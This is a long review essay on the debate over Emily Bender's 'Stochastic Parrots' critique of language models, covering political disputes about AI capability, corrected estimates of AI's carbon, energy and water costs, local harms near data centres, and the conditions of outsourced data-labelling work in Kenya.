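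Schroeder's objection matters for Bender's turn towards refusal. The book shows that public institutions are most receptive to AI when budgets are short and demand is high. An administrator in that position may knowingly buy a poor tool because it cuts the wage bill, and exposing the hype will not change the budget. The Hollywood writers won their terms by stopping work, whatever the studios believed about the technology. Bender and Hanna use the same strike as an example, so they and Schroeder differ mostly in emphasis.

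### The quarrel over the left

In February 2026 the writer Dan Kagan-Kans turned the debate towards political strategy, arguing in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* that left-wing intellectuals in America had persuaded themselves not to take the technology seriously. He found the view that LLMs only predict or rearrange words in *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*, and he held Bender more responsible for that view than anyone else.

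Kagan-Kans thinks Bender's readers have mistaken a philosophical position for a measurement. Her claim that form alone cannot teach meaning is about what is possible "in principle", so no improvement in performance could prove her wrong. People who repeat the idea third-hand think it describes what the systems can do. He compares them to conservatives who argued that carbon dioxide makes up too little of the atmosphere to warm the planet. In both cases, he says, people treat a description of the mechanism as proof that the effect must be small.

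Kagan-Kans thinks that calling AI a con makes its opponents politically passive, because they then have only to expose it or wait for the bubble to burst. In the autumn of 2025 *n+1* predicted that progress would stall, a few weeks before the release of three much stronger models. He argues that hardly anyone on the left is working out what to do about mass job losses, how a treaty might slow a race to superintelligence, or how governments could use AI to improve public services. He also cites a survey in which 44 per cent of Republican political consultants used AI for work every day, compared with 28 per cent of Democratic ones.

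He accepts harm only in general terms. He says there are valid reasons to dislike AI's very existence, and plenty to distrust the people who run the companies, but he hardly mentions energy, training data or data workers, so his essay does not address most of the harms case. He argues that the capability claim makes the harms case less effective, because it leads the people most likely to act on that case to think there is little to act against.

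Catherine Bracy makes a similar argument as a campaigner. Her organisation, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 labour, civil rights, consumer and other groups that seek controls on AI in California. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy argues that AI is already reshaping society, so whether it is as transformative as its makers claim does not matter politically. Her main point is that people cannot build a movement against a technology they have dismissed as unimportant. She keeps the critique of corporate power, saying "we won't win without it". But she thinks phrases such as "surveillance capitalism" do not move most people, while conservatives such as Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, talk to them about their children, their relationships and the dignity of work. Bender could follow Bracy's advice without giving up any of her claims about harm.

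The conservative columnist Ross Douthat had the same complaint in *The left need sharper AI politics*, describing a progressive "dismissiveness of AI capacity" that was losing touch with how fast the technology was advancing.

The journalist Brian Merchant, author of a history of the Luddites, disagreed with Kagan-Kans about who was losing. In *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, he points to polls in which Americans are more worried than enthusiastic, campaigns against data centres, majority support for state laws to rein in AI, and the popularity of the 2023 strikes. Much of this, he argues, grew out of left-wing and liberal criticism of AI's effects on labour, its energy use and its use of artists' work without consent. He also attributes some of the opposition to industry leaders' repeated statements that they mean to automate everyone's job.

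Later figures support Merchant about the public mood. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reported a June poll in which 49 per cent supported a moratorium on new data centres and 16 per cent opposed one. According to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power*, local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects, worth $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025. The figures do not show that the left is winning. Bannon, like Bernie Sanders, attacks AI as a threat to working people, and someone who fears that AI works too well could support a moratorium as readily as someone who thinks it is a con.

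Kagan-Kans and Merchant can both be right, because they are describing different people. Kagan-Kans wrote about magazines and universities, and made exceptions for politicians such as Sanders. Merchant's evidence comes from unions, artists, campaigners and voters. Merchant also does not defend the idea that AI is useless. He accepted in an interview with Jon Bateman, *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (2026), that it can write code, though people still have to check the result. He is more interested in what managers can do with it.

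Gita Jackson defended Bender on capability as well, arguing in Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited* that predicting the next token remains a simple calculation even if a machine does it billions of times. That is a poor argument, since all software consists of simple operations repeated many times. Jackson's better argument is that people on the left like high-speed trains and mRNA vaccines, and judge AI by whether it improves their lives and livelihoods. As far as Jackson can tell, AI mainly benefits those who make money from it, while writers watch their industry shrink. This argument doesn't depend on whether LLMs understand language, and Kagan-Kans's essay doesn't address it.

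### What "stochastic parrot" now covers

Some of the dispute is about the phrase "stochastic parrot". Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's authors, narrowed it in March 2026 in a post titled "No, 'AI' is not a Stochastic Parrot". She applies it to language models but not to the AI systems that companies build around them, such as a chatbot that can search the web or run code. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, replies to Mitchell in an added note, since its writer saw her post only after finishing the essay. The note and a reader's comment quote her at some length. Mitchell says that a model produces small spans that make a probable continuation, rather than repeating its training text verbatim. She adds that the phrase was meant to name the logical error of associating fluent language with intelligence and concluding that a fluent machine must be intelligent.

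In the note, the LessWrong writer accepts that people humanise machines too readily, but denies that this was the original point of the phrase "stochastic parrot". The essay separates seven claims that people make when they apply the phrase to an LLM. One is that the model is only a table of which words follow which, and the essay treats this as refuted. Another is that a model lacks whatever internal process reasoning requires, which is harder to settle because people disagree about what reasoning is. A third is that a model cannot be held accountable for what it says. No advance in engineering could refute that claim, because accountability is a social practice. Critics who use the phrase in different senses can appear to agree, and someone who loses the argument over one sense can switch to another. A commenter defended the 2021 paper on one point, noting that it describes "big steps"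 between the old word-counting models and Transformers, and so does not treat them as the same.

Bender's claim that no one takes responsibility for generated text matters most to the case about harms, and it does not depend on how well the model reasons.

Salvaggio includes accountability in his own definition, roughly "systems that produce fluent text with no informed intention and operate without accountability". In his close reading of October 2026, he tests this definition against the paper's statement that generated text is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. He readily accepts the part about intent, because a model has no message of its own and conveys the intentions of the company that built it. He thinks a model contains a picture of how people write about the world, not of the world itself, and that giving it live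 train times makes it more useful without changing this. He has most trouble with the claim about the reader, because companies use people's ratings of answers to adjust their chatbots, and so fit the text to an imagined reader.

He also raises an easy objection to the paper's next sentence, which says the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. The objection is that much of the web is people doing exactly that. He replies that the data preserve the form of those exchanges without the intention behind them: "a dog can go to church, but it cannot be Catholic".

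Earlier in the year, in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, Salvaggio (2026) had defended the harms case while dropping the idea that AI is useless. He writes that "systems that don't work would pose no threat to labor", and that systems nobody uses would pose no threat to the environment. On this view, better models make the criticism more urgent. He was writing about agents, which use language models to carry out multi-step tasks, often by writing and running code. Agents that work in loops use more computing than purpose-built software, and their errors are harder to trace. For example, an agent might write a household budget program with a fixed number that suits the single man who requested it but causes overdraft fees for a single mother who borrows it.

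Bender did not welcome Salvaggio's help, and he reproduced their exchange in Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*. She first read only his opening sentence, "AI technology is advancing". After reading on, she asked what he meant by "AI" and how he was measuring the advance. He had urged critics to discuss the limits of the models "without denying what they can do". She took this to mean that she and her co-authors had denied something, and asked what he thought the models could do. He answered that they generate text, code or images, and sometimes give people what they ask for.

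Salvaggio overstates his case when he maintains that expert criticism of LLMs never depended on their being useless, and he admits that he had not yet read *The AI Con*. In a passage quoted on Bentham's Bulldog, Bender and Hanna deny that AI development is inevitable, partly because the technology "does not work, nor is it helpful" for most people on earth. But Salvaggio's argument doesn't need the historical claim, because a critic can accept that the systems are useful and still ask who is harmed by them. Ray and Guest (2026) do this in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, where they reject both dismissing LLMs and softening criticism as the models improve. They ask "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost", and their answer includes the displacement of work done largely by women.

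Few of these writers dispute what Bender says about training data or corporate power, and several never discuss either. In the table, "accepts" means the writer agrees with her. The capability column covers both her claim that language models do not understand and her claim that they are of little use. Mitchell's entries on the harms come from the 2021 paper.

| Party | Environment | Labour | Data | Power | Capability |
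|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lissack | Disputes | Silent | Disputes the remedy | Silent | Accepts lack of understanding |
| Goldberg | Accepts, but not the link to size | Silent | Accepts in part | Silent | Accepts the "parrot" description |
| Lawson | Accepts | Accepts in part | Silent | Silent | Disputes |
| Bentham's Bulldog | Disputes | Disputes | Silent | Silent | Disputes |
| Schroeder | Accepts | Accepts | Silent | Accepts, wants more | Accepts |
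| Kagan-Kans | Silent | Accepts in part | Silent | Accepts in part | Disputes |
| Bracy | Silent | Accepts | Silent | Accepts | Disputes that AI is unimportant |
| Merchant | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Disputes uselessness |
| Jackson | Silent | Accepts | Silent | Accepts | Accepts |
| Mitchell | Accepts | Silent | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts "parrot" for models only |
| Salvaggio | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Disputes uselessness |

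## Energy, carbon and water: how large the cost is and who bears it

### The 284 tonnes

Bender and colleagues supported the environmental part of their case by comparing the emissions of an average person, about 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, with the estimated 284 tonnes from training one language-processing model. They took the second figure from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum's *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), which also gave the lifetime emissions of a car, including fuel. Training the model had emitted about as much as five cars, and reporters later repeated the car comparison as if it applied to any AI model.

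The model translated English into German and had 213 million parameters. Strubell and colleagues estimated that an ordinary training run for it caused only 192 pounds (87 kilograms) of emissions. The 284-tonne figure was for the neural architecture search that produced the $150,000 translation gain. In such a search, a program selects how many layers a network will have and how they connect. It proposes a design, briefly trains a model with that design, scores the result, and uses the scores to propose better designs. David So and colleagues at Google ran this search. Their program tried 15,000 designs and stopped training more than 13,000 at the first checkpoint. The team then trained the best 20 in full. The result was the Evolved Transformer, a design that other developers could use without repeating the search.

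Bender and colleagues wrote mistakenly that Strubell's team had trained this model. The team had estimated its emissions from So's published description, which gave a total of 979 million training steps. An ordinary run takes 300,000 steps, so the search was as long as about 3,260 ordinary runs. At 87 kilograms per run, that comes to 284 tonnes. This estimate is right only if each step of the search emitted as much as a step of ordinary training.

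A less famous figure in the same paper has firmer support, because Strubell and colleagues had complete logs and did not have to guess what each training job involved. Developing one of their own language-analysis models took 4,789 jobs over about six months. They estimated the total emissions at 36 tonnes, as much as an average person causes in seven years. Training the finished model once caused 39 pounds (about 18 kilograms) of emissions, so here too trial and error accounted for nearly all of the total.

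### Google's correction

In April 2021, a month after Bender presented the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, researchers at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, published a correction to Strubell and colleagues' estimate for the search by So's team. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) was written with access to the records of the search. Its co-authors included So and Jeff Dean, who had complained that Bender's draft ignored work on efficiency. They explained that So's team had searched using a scaled-down version of the task, with a smaller model and smaller batches of text, and had scaled up only the best designs. Strubell and colleagues had assumed full size throughout. Patterson and colleagues admitted that the mistake was easy to make because So's paper scattered the relevant details over several subsections.

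They concluded that the true figure was 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. The table works through the steps.

| Change | Calculation | Divide by | Tonnes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | | | 284 |
| Smaller batches, so one chip does the work of eight | 8 ÷ 1 | 8 | 35.5 |
| Smaller model, so each step takes less time | 0.00028 ÷ 0.00012 hours | 2.3 | 15.2 |
| Google's own chips, which do more work per watt | (117,480 ÷ 32,633 hours) × (189 ÷ 208 watts) | 3.3 | 4.6 |
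| Less energy for cooling and other overheads | 1.58 ÷ 1.10 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Carbon content of the electricity | 0.433 ÷ 0.431 kg per kilowatt-hour | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The overhead figures give the total electricity a data centre draws for each unit that reaches its computers. Multiplying the factors before rounding gives 88, so the reported overestimate is correct. The records of the search also support this figure. Two hundred chips ran for 6.8 days at an average of 208 watts each, which used about 7,500 kilowatt-hours including overheads. At the carbon content of Georgia's electricity, that produced 3.2 tonnes of carbon emissions.

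Only the first two changes correct a mistake. Strubell and colleagues were estimating the search's emissions on widely available processors in an average data centre. The correct figure for that is 15.2 tonnes, so their estimate was about 19 times too high. The remaining factor of almost five reflects Google's better chips and data centres, which a university group renting ordinary processors in 2019 might not have had.

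Patterson and colleagues also corrected the account of the search's purpose, comparing it to using a supercomputer to design a more efficient light bulb. They argued that the emissions from the simulation should not be added to every bulb the factory makes. When Google trained a chatbot called Meena, using the Evolved Transformer, the design the search had found, saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions, about 15 times what the search had produced.

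Training a large language model can still emit a lot of carbon. In the same paper, Patterson and colleagues put the emissions from training GPT-3 at 552 tonnes, nearly twice the figure they had just refuted, and GPT-3 was a far better example of the models that worried Bender and her co-authors. They considered even this modest compared with other activities, equating it to about three return flights by a full passenger jet between San Francisco and New York. Their results also supported Goldberg's objection that parameter counts are a poor guide to energy use. Google's Switch Transformer had more than eight times as many parameters as GPT-3 but took about a seventh of the energy to train, because it uses only a small fraction of its parameters for any one token.

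### Training has grown, and so has the work before it

Applying the 284-tonne figure to an ordinary training run of the translation model overstates its emissions by a factor of more than 3,000, but the figure is now too low for a leading language model. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell co-wrote, compares it with what developers report. Google reports 1,248 tonnes for its Gemma family of models, more than four times as much, and Meta reports 11,390 tonnes for Llama 3, 40 times as much.

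Google's researchers had expected the opposite trend. In a follow-up, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), Patterson and several colleagues calculated that better models, chips, data centres and locations could together cut the emissions from a given training task 65-fold. Efficiency has improved greatly, but developers have used the savings to train bigger models. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year.

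Published figures such as Meta's cover only the final training run. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted everything that went into Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger of its two sizes has 32 billion parameters, fewer than a fifth as many as GPT-3. Final training runs caused 647 tonnes of emissions. Failed runs, tests of different settings and comparisons between datasets caused another 2,757 tonnes, and using models to write training text caused 675. Including a share of the emissions from making the chips, the total was 4,251 tonnes, equal to the annual emissions of 850 average people. Leaving out the computing used to generate text, 82 per cent went on development, so a developer who reported only the final runs would understate the impact about fivefold.

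Morrison and colleagues also compared two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model, one that answers directly and a reasoning model that writes out long intermediate steps first. The last stage of training, which differs between the two versions, took 17 times as much energy for the reasoning model. Most of that energy went on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem many times and a training program checks the answers and strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, and producing them used 87 per cent of the energy in that stage.

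Producing those attempts is inference, even though it happens during training, so training and inference are harder to separate than they were in 2021. Inference for customers has also grown. Patterson and colleagues reported that Nvidia put it at 80 to 90 per cent of machine-learning computing, and *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) puts it at the vast majority of AI's energy use. Bender and her co-authors' reasoning on this point has held up better than their headline number. They warned that this growth might happen, and suggested that a model that took a lot of energy to train could be the better choice if it took little to run.

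### What one prompt uses

For years, the commonly quoted figure for the energy ChatGPT uses to answer a question was 3 watt-hours (Wh), or "ten times a Google search". A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, a thousandth of the kilowatt-hour on a household bill. Luccioni and colleagues traced the figure to a 2023 remark by the chairman of Google's parent company, who said that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a search. Someone then multiplied Google's 2009 figure for a search, 0.3 Wh, by ten. The chairman had no inside knowledge of ChatGPT, and search engines had changed completely since 2009. Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use and found that 53 repeated either the 3 Wh figure or the comparison with a Google search.

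Google published a much better figure in August 2025. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the median text prompt to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 Wh, as much as a television uses in nine seconds. They measured the electricity going into the machines, added cooling and other overheads, and divided by the number of prompts. The specialised AI chips used 0.14 Wh, and the ordinary processors and memory used 0.06 Wh. Idle reserve machines and the overheads used 0.02 Wh each. Counting only the AI chips in the most efficient data centres would have given 0.10 Wh.

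To calculate the median, Google ranked its models by their average energy per prompt, then took the average for the model that served the middle prompt. A few very long or difficult prompts can use a great deal of energy without changing this figure. They would raise the mean, which is needed to calculate total consumption, but Google did not publish the mean. The study also leaves out training and covers only text.

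Google's carbon figure, 0.03 grams per prompt, depends on its choice to deduct the clean energy it bought. In 2024 the electricity grids that supplied its data centres emitted 345 grams per kilowatt-hour on average, but Google counted 94 after the deduction. Without it, the electricity for a median prompt causes about 0.08 grams of emissions instead of 0.02. The hardware adds 0.01 grams in either case.

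Researchers dispute whether Google deserves the credit. Strubell and colleagues argued in 2019 that renewable energy is limited by the equipment available to produce it, so a network trained on wind power may be using electricity that could have heated a family's home. Bender and colleagues repeated the point. Patterson and colleagues replied that the supply is not fixed, because long contracts with wind and solar companies help finance new plants. The answer depends on whether those plants would have been built without the contracts, which can't be determined from a company's annual total of clean energy purchases. The figure for a single question is tiny either way.

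Other estimates for simple chat are closer to Google's than earlier disputes suggest. OpenAI's Sam Altman gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query but did not explain what the figure included. Bahi (2026) adjusted the 134 published estimates in the *TokWatt* database to count the same equipment. Five estimates for standard chatbots then fell between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot is higher because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

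The agreement ends with more demanding tasks.

| Task | Best estimate (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | Seven estimates, including Google's measurement |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | Ten estimates, nine from one modelling study |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | One person's records |
| A programmer's day with agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | Two people's records |

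All four estimates are Bahi's. The top of the range for reasoning is close to the 33.8 Wh that *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites for a GPT-5 request with a long input and a high reasoning setting. The figure for an agent's task comes from the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, who examined eight weeks of his own work in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. He typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which called the underlying model about 14,000 times and processed 3.2 billion tokens. About 96 per cent of these tokens were earlier material that the model reread at each step, and about 0.4 per cent were text it produced.

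Hausfather knew the token counts exactly but had to estimate the energy per token, since Anthropic does not publish it. His central estimate was 170 kilowatt-hours, or 150 Wh per prompt, roughly 600 times Google's median. The uncertainty is about a factor of two in either direction, mostly because nobody outside the companies knows how much energy rereading takes. Hausfather is also a heavy user who sometimes runs several agents at once. The other records in Bahi's database, from the programmer Simon Couch, show 41 Wh for a typical session, against about 600 for Hausfather. Agents clearly use far more energy than chat, but records from two enthusiasts are not enough to establish how much a typical user's agent consumes.

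### From a prompt to a year

Estimates of the yearly energy used by prompts depend on the energy assumed per prompt and the number of prompts. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) starts from 0.3 Wh per query and reaches 750 megawatt-hours a day, which implies 2.5 billion daily queries. Over a year, that comes to about 0.27 terawatt-hours (TWh). According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, all the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025. Simple queries at this volume would therefore account for about 0.06 per cent of that total.

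AI as a whole can still use a lot of electricity despite this small share. Data centres also store files, stream video and run company software, but Bahi cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that servers built for AI will use 31 per cent of data-centre electricity in 2026. Most of that must go to training, experiments, images, video, reasoning and agents, or to spare capacity, because short text answers use far too little electricity to explain it.

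Bahi shows how much the result depends on the kind of use. If a billion people each asked a chatbot every day for 20 short answers, three reasoned answers, one discussion of a long document and two images, and gave an agent one task, each would use 176 Wh a day, 85 per cent of it for the agent. Together they would use 64 TWh a year, 13 per cent of what all data centres used in 2025. If each person instead asked for 20 short answers and gave an agent ten tasks a day, the total would be 550 TWh a year, more than all data centres used in 2025. No such population of users exists yet, but 10 million people working at the second rate would still use 5.5 TWh a year, 20 times as much as the 2.5 billion daily queries.

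Efficiency gains complicate any forecast because they have so far led people to use more computing. Google's median prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier, mostly because of better models. But electricity demand from data centres still grew by 17 per cent in 2025, against 3 per cent for electricity overall, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The agency found that energy per task was falling at an unprecedented rate while more people used AI and used it for more demanding work. Hausfather makes the same point about chips, which do roughly 150 times as much calculation per unit of energy as in 2016.

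The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3 per cent of the world's electricity. The growth is concentrated in a few countries. The IEA expects data centres to account for almost half of the increase in electricity demand in the United States up to 2030, and more than half in Japan. Data centres' carbon dioxide emissions are still small. Ostrovsky cites an IEA estimate that they make up less than 1 per cent of the global total, and AI accounts for only part of that.

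### Water

Published water figures differ even more than energy figures, largely because researchers count different things. Data centres can evaporate water on site to carry away heat, and many power stations evaporate water to generate the electricity that data centres buy. Making the chips also uses water. Researchers must also choose whether to count withdrawal (all the water a site takes in) or consumption (the part it does not return). Google consumes about 80 per cent of what it withdraws.

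Elsworth and colleagues reported that a median Gemini prompt consumes 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. They counted cooling water at Google's data centres but not water used to generate electricity. The main data centre in the Olmo 3 study, in Texas, has a closed-loop cooling system that evaporates no water, so its operation consumed water only at power stations, at 1.29 litres per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, generating electricity for the median Gemini prompt would add 0.31 millilitres and more than double the total, though the true amount depends on which power stations supply Google. Older estimates cited by Elsworth and colleagues are much higher, at 10 to 50 millilitres for a GPT-3 response and, from the French company Mistral, 45 millilitres for a page-long answer.

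At 0.26 millilitres each, 2.5 billion prompts a day consume about 237 million litres of water a year, as much as about 2,100 Americans use. Including the water used by power stations, at the Texan rate, raises the total to what about 4,600 Americans use. An agent's task that uses 150 Wh takes roughly a third of a litre on the same assumptions. Developing Olmo 3 took 15.9 million litres, as much as one American uses in 140 years.

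Bentham's Bulldog complained that *The AI Con* gives water figures without comparisons, and the blogger Andy Masley has developed this complaint at length. He argues that AI uses little water compared with farming, industry or even golf courses, and that writers alarm readers by quoting large numbers of litres on their own, often without saying that much of the water was used to generate electricity. The figures above support him on national totals and individual use.

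Masley also found a serious error in *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI by the journalist Karen Hao. Hao had written that a data centre Google planned in Cerrillos, a district of greater Santiago in Chile, could use over a thousand times as much water as the district's 88,000 residents. Google's plans allowed for 169 litres a second, or 14.6 million litres a day. If that were a thousand times what the residents used, each would be using a sixth of a litre a day for drinking, cooking and washing. The error came from confusing litres with cubic metres, which hold a thousand litres each. Hao has since corrected the passage.

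Even after the correction, the maximum of 14.6 million litres a day equals 166 litres for each resident of Cerrillos, about what a person in a city uses at home. One building could have taken as much water as everyone in the district, in a region that had suffered years of drought. Google later said it would redesign the project with air cooling. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the municipal supply in 2021. Masley's comparison with golf courses doesn't address the strain on such a town, because saving water on a golf course elsewhere does not add to the town's supply.

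Since 2023, Google's policy has been to use air cooling at new data centres where water is scarce. But companies cool with water partly because it takes less electricity, so saving water can mean using more energy. Two data centres can also run the same model with very different effects on water, so Morrison and colleagues want regulators to concentrate on cooling systems and sources of electricity.

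### Why the figures support different conclusions

For a person deciding whether to ask a chatbot for a recipe, the relevant figure is the environmental impact of one prompt, which is small enough to give little reason to hesitate. Ostrovsky calculates that an average American household would have to send more than 400 messages a day to raise its energy use by 1 per cent. Even Hausfather's year of heavy agent use would cause about 370 kilograms of emissions, or 2 per cent of an average American's total. These figures weaken any argument for refusing to use language models that rests on one user's direct emissions, but they don't address Bender and Muldowney's argument that users support the companies.

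A government planning power stations has to look at total demand and how fast it is growing, because the energy used per prompt can fall every year while the total doubles, as has been happening. National averages are a poor guide for someone who lives beside a data centre, because a gas turbine can make the air worse in one neighbourhood while adding almost nothing to a country's emissions.

Good data on text prompts can also distract from missing data elsewhere. Google has described a median text prompt in detail, but no company has published comparable measurements for its agents. Luccioni and colleagues found that 84 per cent of traffic in May 2025 through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, went to models with no direct or indirect disclosure of environmental impact. Bender and colleagues had asked researchers to report their energy use, but the share of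 notable models with directly published figures peaked at 10 per cent in 2022 and fell after ChatGPT's release.

### Who bears the cost

The 2021 paper's moral argument was that climate change harms people in the Maldives and Sudan, while nobody was building large models for their languages, Dhivehi and Sudanese Arabic. The sea may cover much of the Maldives by 2100.

Climate change is harming these countries, but very little of the harm comes from language models. Stopping all AI would remove well under 1 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. The harm is still unfair, because people who cause even a small harm for their own convenience owe something to those who suffer it. But the same complaint applies much more strongly to flying, driving and heating large houses. The complaint against AI will become stronger if electricity demand grows as the IEA expects and gas supplies much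 of it.

The claim about benefits has held up less well. Developers now serve many languages with one model, so speakers of a small language can benefit from training text in larger ones. Patterson and colleagues pointed to an early example, a Google system with 600 billion parameters that translated 100 languages into English. Translation improved more for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba, than for Spanish. Training the system caused 4.3 tonnes of emissions, less than an average person causes in a year. The example shows that a very large model can help most with languages that other methods serve badly, though the evidence covers only translation and comes from a company describing its own product.

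Google Translate added Dhivehi in 2022, so at least one large system now covers the paper's first example, though a user in Malé might still get much better answers in English. Sudanese Arabic is harder to judge. Chatbots write fluent standard Arabic, which educated Sudanese can read, but that proves little about how well they handle the everyday speech of Khartoum, which differs in vocabulary and grammar and has left far less text to learn from. War has also cut off electricity and internet access for many people in Sudan since 2023, so they could not use even a model that understood them perfectly. The 2021 contrast between English speakers with models and everyone else without them is now too sharp, but people in the Maldives and Sudan still do not benefit as much as English speakers.

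Bender and colleagues also wrote that marginalised people in rich countries are the most likely to live with pollution. Memphis, Tennessee, is a better example of this than either of their own. Elon Musk's company xAI installed gas turbines there, reportedly without pollution controls, to power the data centre where it trained its model Grok 4. Researchers at the University of Tennessee, working for *Time* magazine, found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, then rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods. Many of the people living closest to the site, in the south-west of the city, are Black, and they had no more say than anyone else in whether Grok was worth building.

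Memphis is not typical. Many data centres are far from homes or draw all their power from the grid. But grid connections are scarce, and companies in a hurry increasingly build their own generators. Hausfather reports that natural gas accounts for nearly three quarters of the on-site generation planned for American data centres. Ostrovsky estimates that about 65 per cent of data centres' energy now comes from non-renewable sources, up from 60 per cent in 2020 and above the 57 per cent for the American grid as a whole.

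The evidence on electricity bills is more mixed. A new data centre can raise prices if the local utility has to build power lines and stations for it and spreads the cost over all its customers. It can also lower them if the network has spare capacity and the fixed costs are spread over more sales. Ostrovsky cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study in which American states with growing demand tended to have lower retail prices. Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have many data centres, often saw smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025.

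That may be changing. In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale electricity prices in a group of mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76 per cent higher than a year before, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase, or about 19 percentage points, to data centres. Some analysts blame the regional grid operator's forecasts of future demand more than the data centres. Texas also has many new data centres, but its pricing relies less on forecasts, and its increase was close to the national average. Wholesale prices are only part of a household's bill, and whether residents pay more will depend heavily on regulators, who can require a data centre's owner to pay for the lines and power stations the centre needs.

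## Labour: the people who build the systems and the people whose work they change

In 2026, Bender named exploitative labour as the main thing the 2021 paper had left out. In her work since that paper, she has claimed that technology companies underpay and mistreat the people who do data work, and that employers use AI to make other people's jobs worse. Neither claim depends on the other. For example, a company could pay its data workers well and still ruin translators' livelihoods.

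### What data workers do

Much of machine learning starts from examples that people have labelled. To build software that spots pedestrians, a developer collects street photographs, people outline every pedestrian in them, and training adjusts the software until its outlines match theirs. Literary Hub's *How Vulnerable Low-Wage Workers Power AI Algorithms* explains that the software behind self-driving cars and facial recognition cannot learn patterns without such labels.

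A language model needs fewer labels at first, because it learns to predict the next word and the text already contains that word. People become essential when a developer turns the model into a chatbot. Workers first write good answers to sample questions for the model to imitate. Other workers then rank several of the model's answers to the same question. The developer trains a second model to predict these rankings and uses its scores to adjust the chatbot, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the 2022 paper that applied this method to GPT-3.

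Filtering is a separate job. To stop a chatbot from describing child abuse, for instance, a developer may train another program to detect such text. That program also learns from labelled examples, so somebody has to read the passages and mark what each one contains.

Bender also includes people whose work customers attribute to a machine. Her examples are workers in Mexico who take over American self-driving cars when necessary, and workers in India who handled purchases at Amazon's "just walk out" shops. Amazon disputed reports about the shops, saying that these workers mainly labelled video to improve the system and checked only a small minority of visits.

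She cites a 2020 estimate by the research firm Cognilytica that data work takes up about 80 per cent of the effort of making a machine-learning product. That figure is a poor measure of how much of the work low-paid labellers do, because it also covers collecting and cleaning data, and salaried engineers often do the cleaning. It also predates today's chatbots. But it supports the line "AI is always people", which she quotes from her book with Hanna.

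Some of these people are not paid at all. Websites require visitors to prove that they are human by typing distorted words or picking out objects in photographs, and Google has used the answers to train text recognition and driverless cars. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public compare chatbots' answers in return for free access to the models. Bender treats both as ways of getting labour without paying for it. The website tests are the better example, because people who want to read a web page have little choice and may not know what they are contributing to. But a test takes each person a few seconds, which is a much smaller harm than a full-time job reading about torture.

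### Kenya, and the companies between worker and client

AI companies often get data work done through outsourcing firms, which recruit the workers, set their targets and pay them, or through online platforms where people pick up small tasks. Just Tech's *Data Work and Its Layers of Invisibility* calls this "ghost work", a term from the researchers Mary L. Gray and Siddharth Suri, and reports that workers in Asia, Latin America and Africa earn less than $2 an hour.

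Bender pointed out in her February 2026 lecture that a client on such a platform sees a worker's ID number instead of a name. Her encyclopedia article quotes researchers who in 2010 praised Amazon's Mechanical Turk for letting programmers use human work "as a function call", a line of code that requests a result from other software. A programmer can get a label this way without knowing who produced it, how long it took or what the person earned.

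The best-known evidence about outsourcing firms comes from Billy Perrigo's investigation for *TIME*, *The $2 Per Hour Workers Who Made ChatGPT Safer*, published in January 2023. In late 2021 OpenAI hired one such firm, Sama, whose staff in Kenya labelled passages about sexual abuse, violence and hatred to help build a filter. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, while the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. Workers told Perrigo they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and all four he interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally.

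Sama replied that the target was 70 passages, that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the $12.50 also had to cover benefits, managers and premises. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It defended the work as necessary for keeping violent and sexual material out of its systems.

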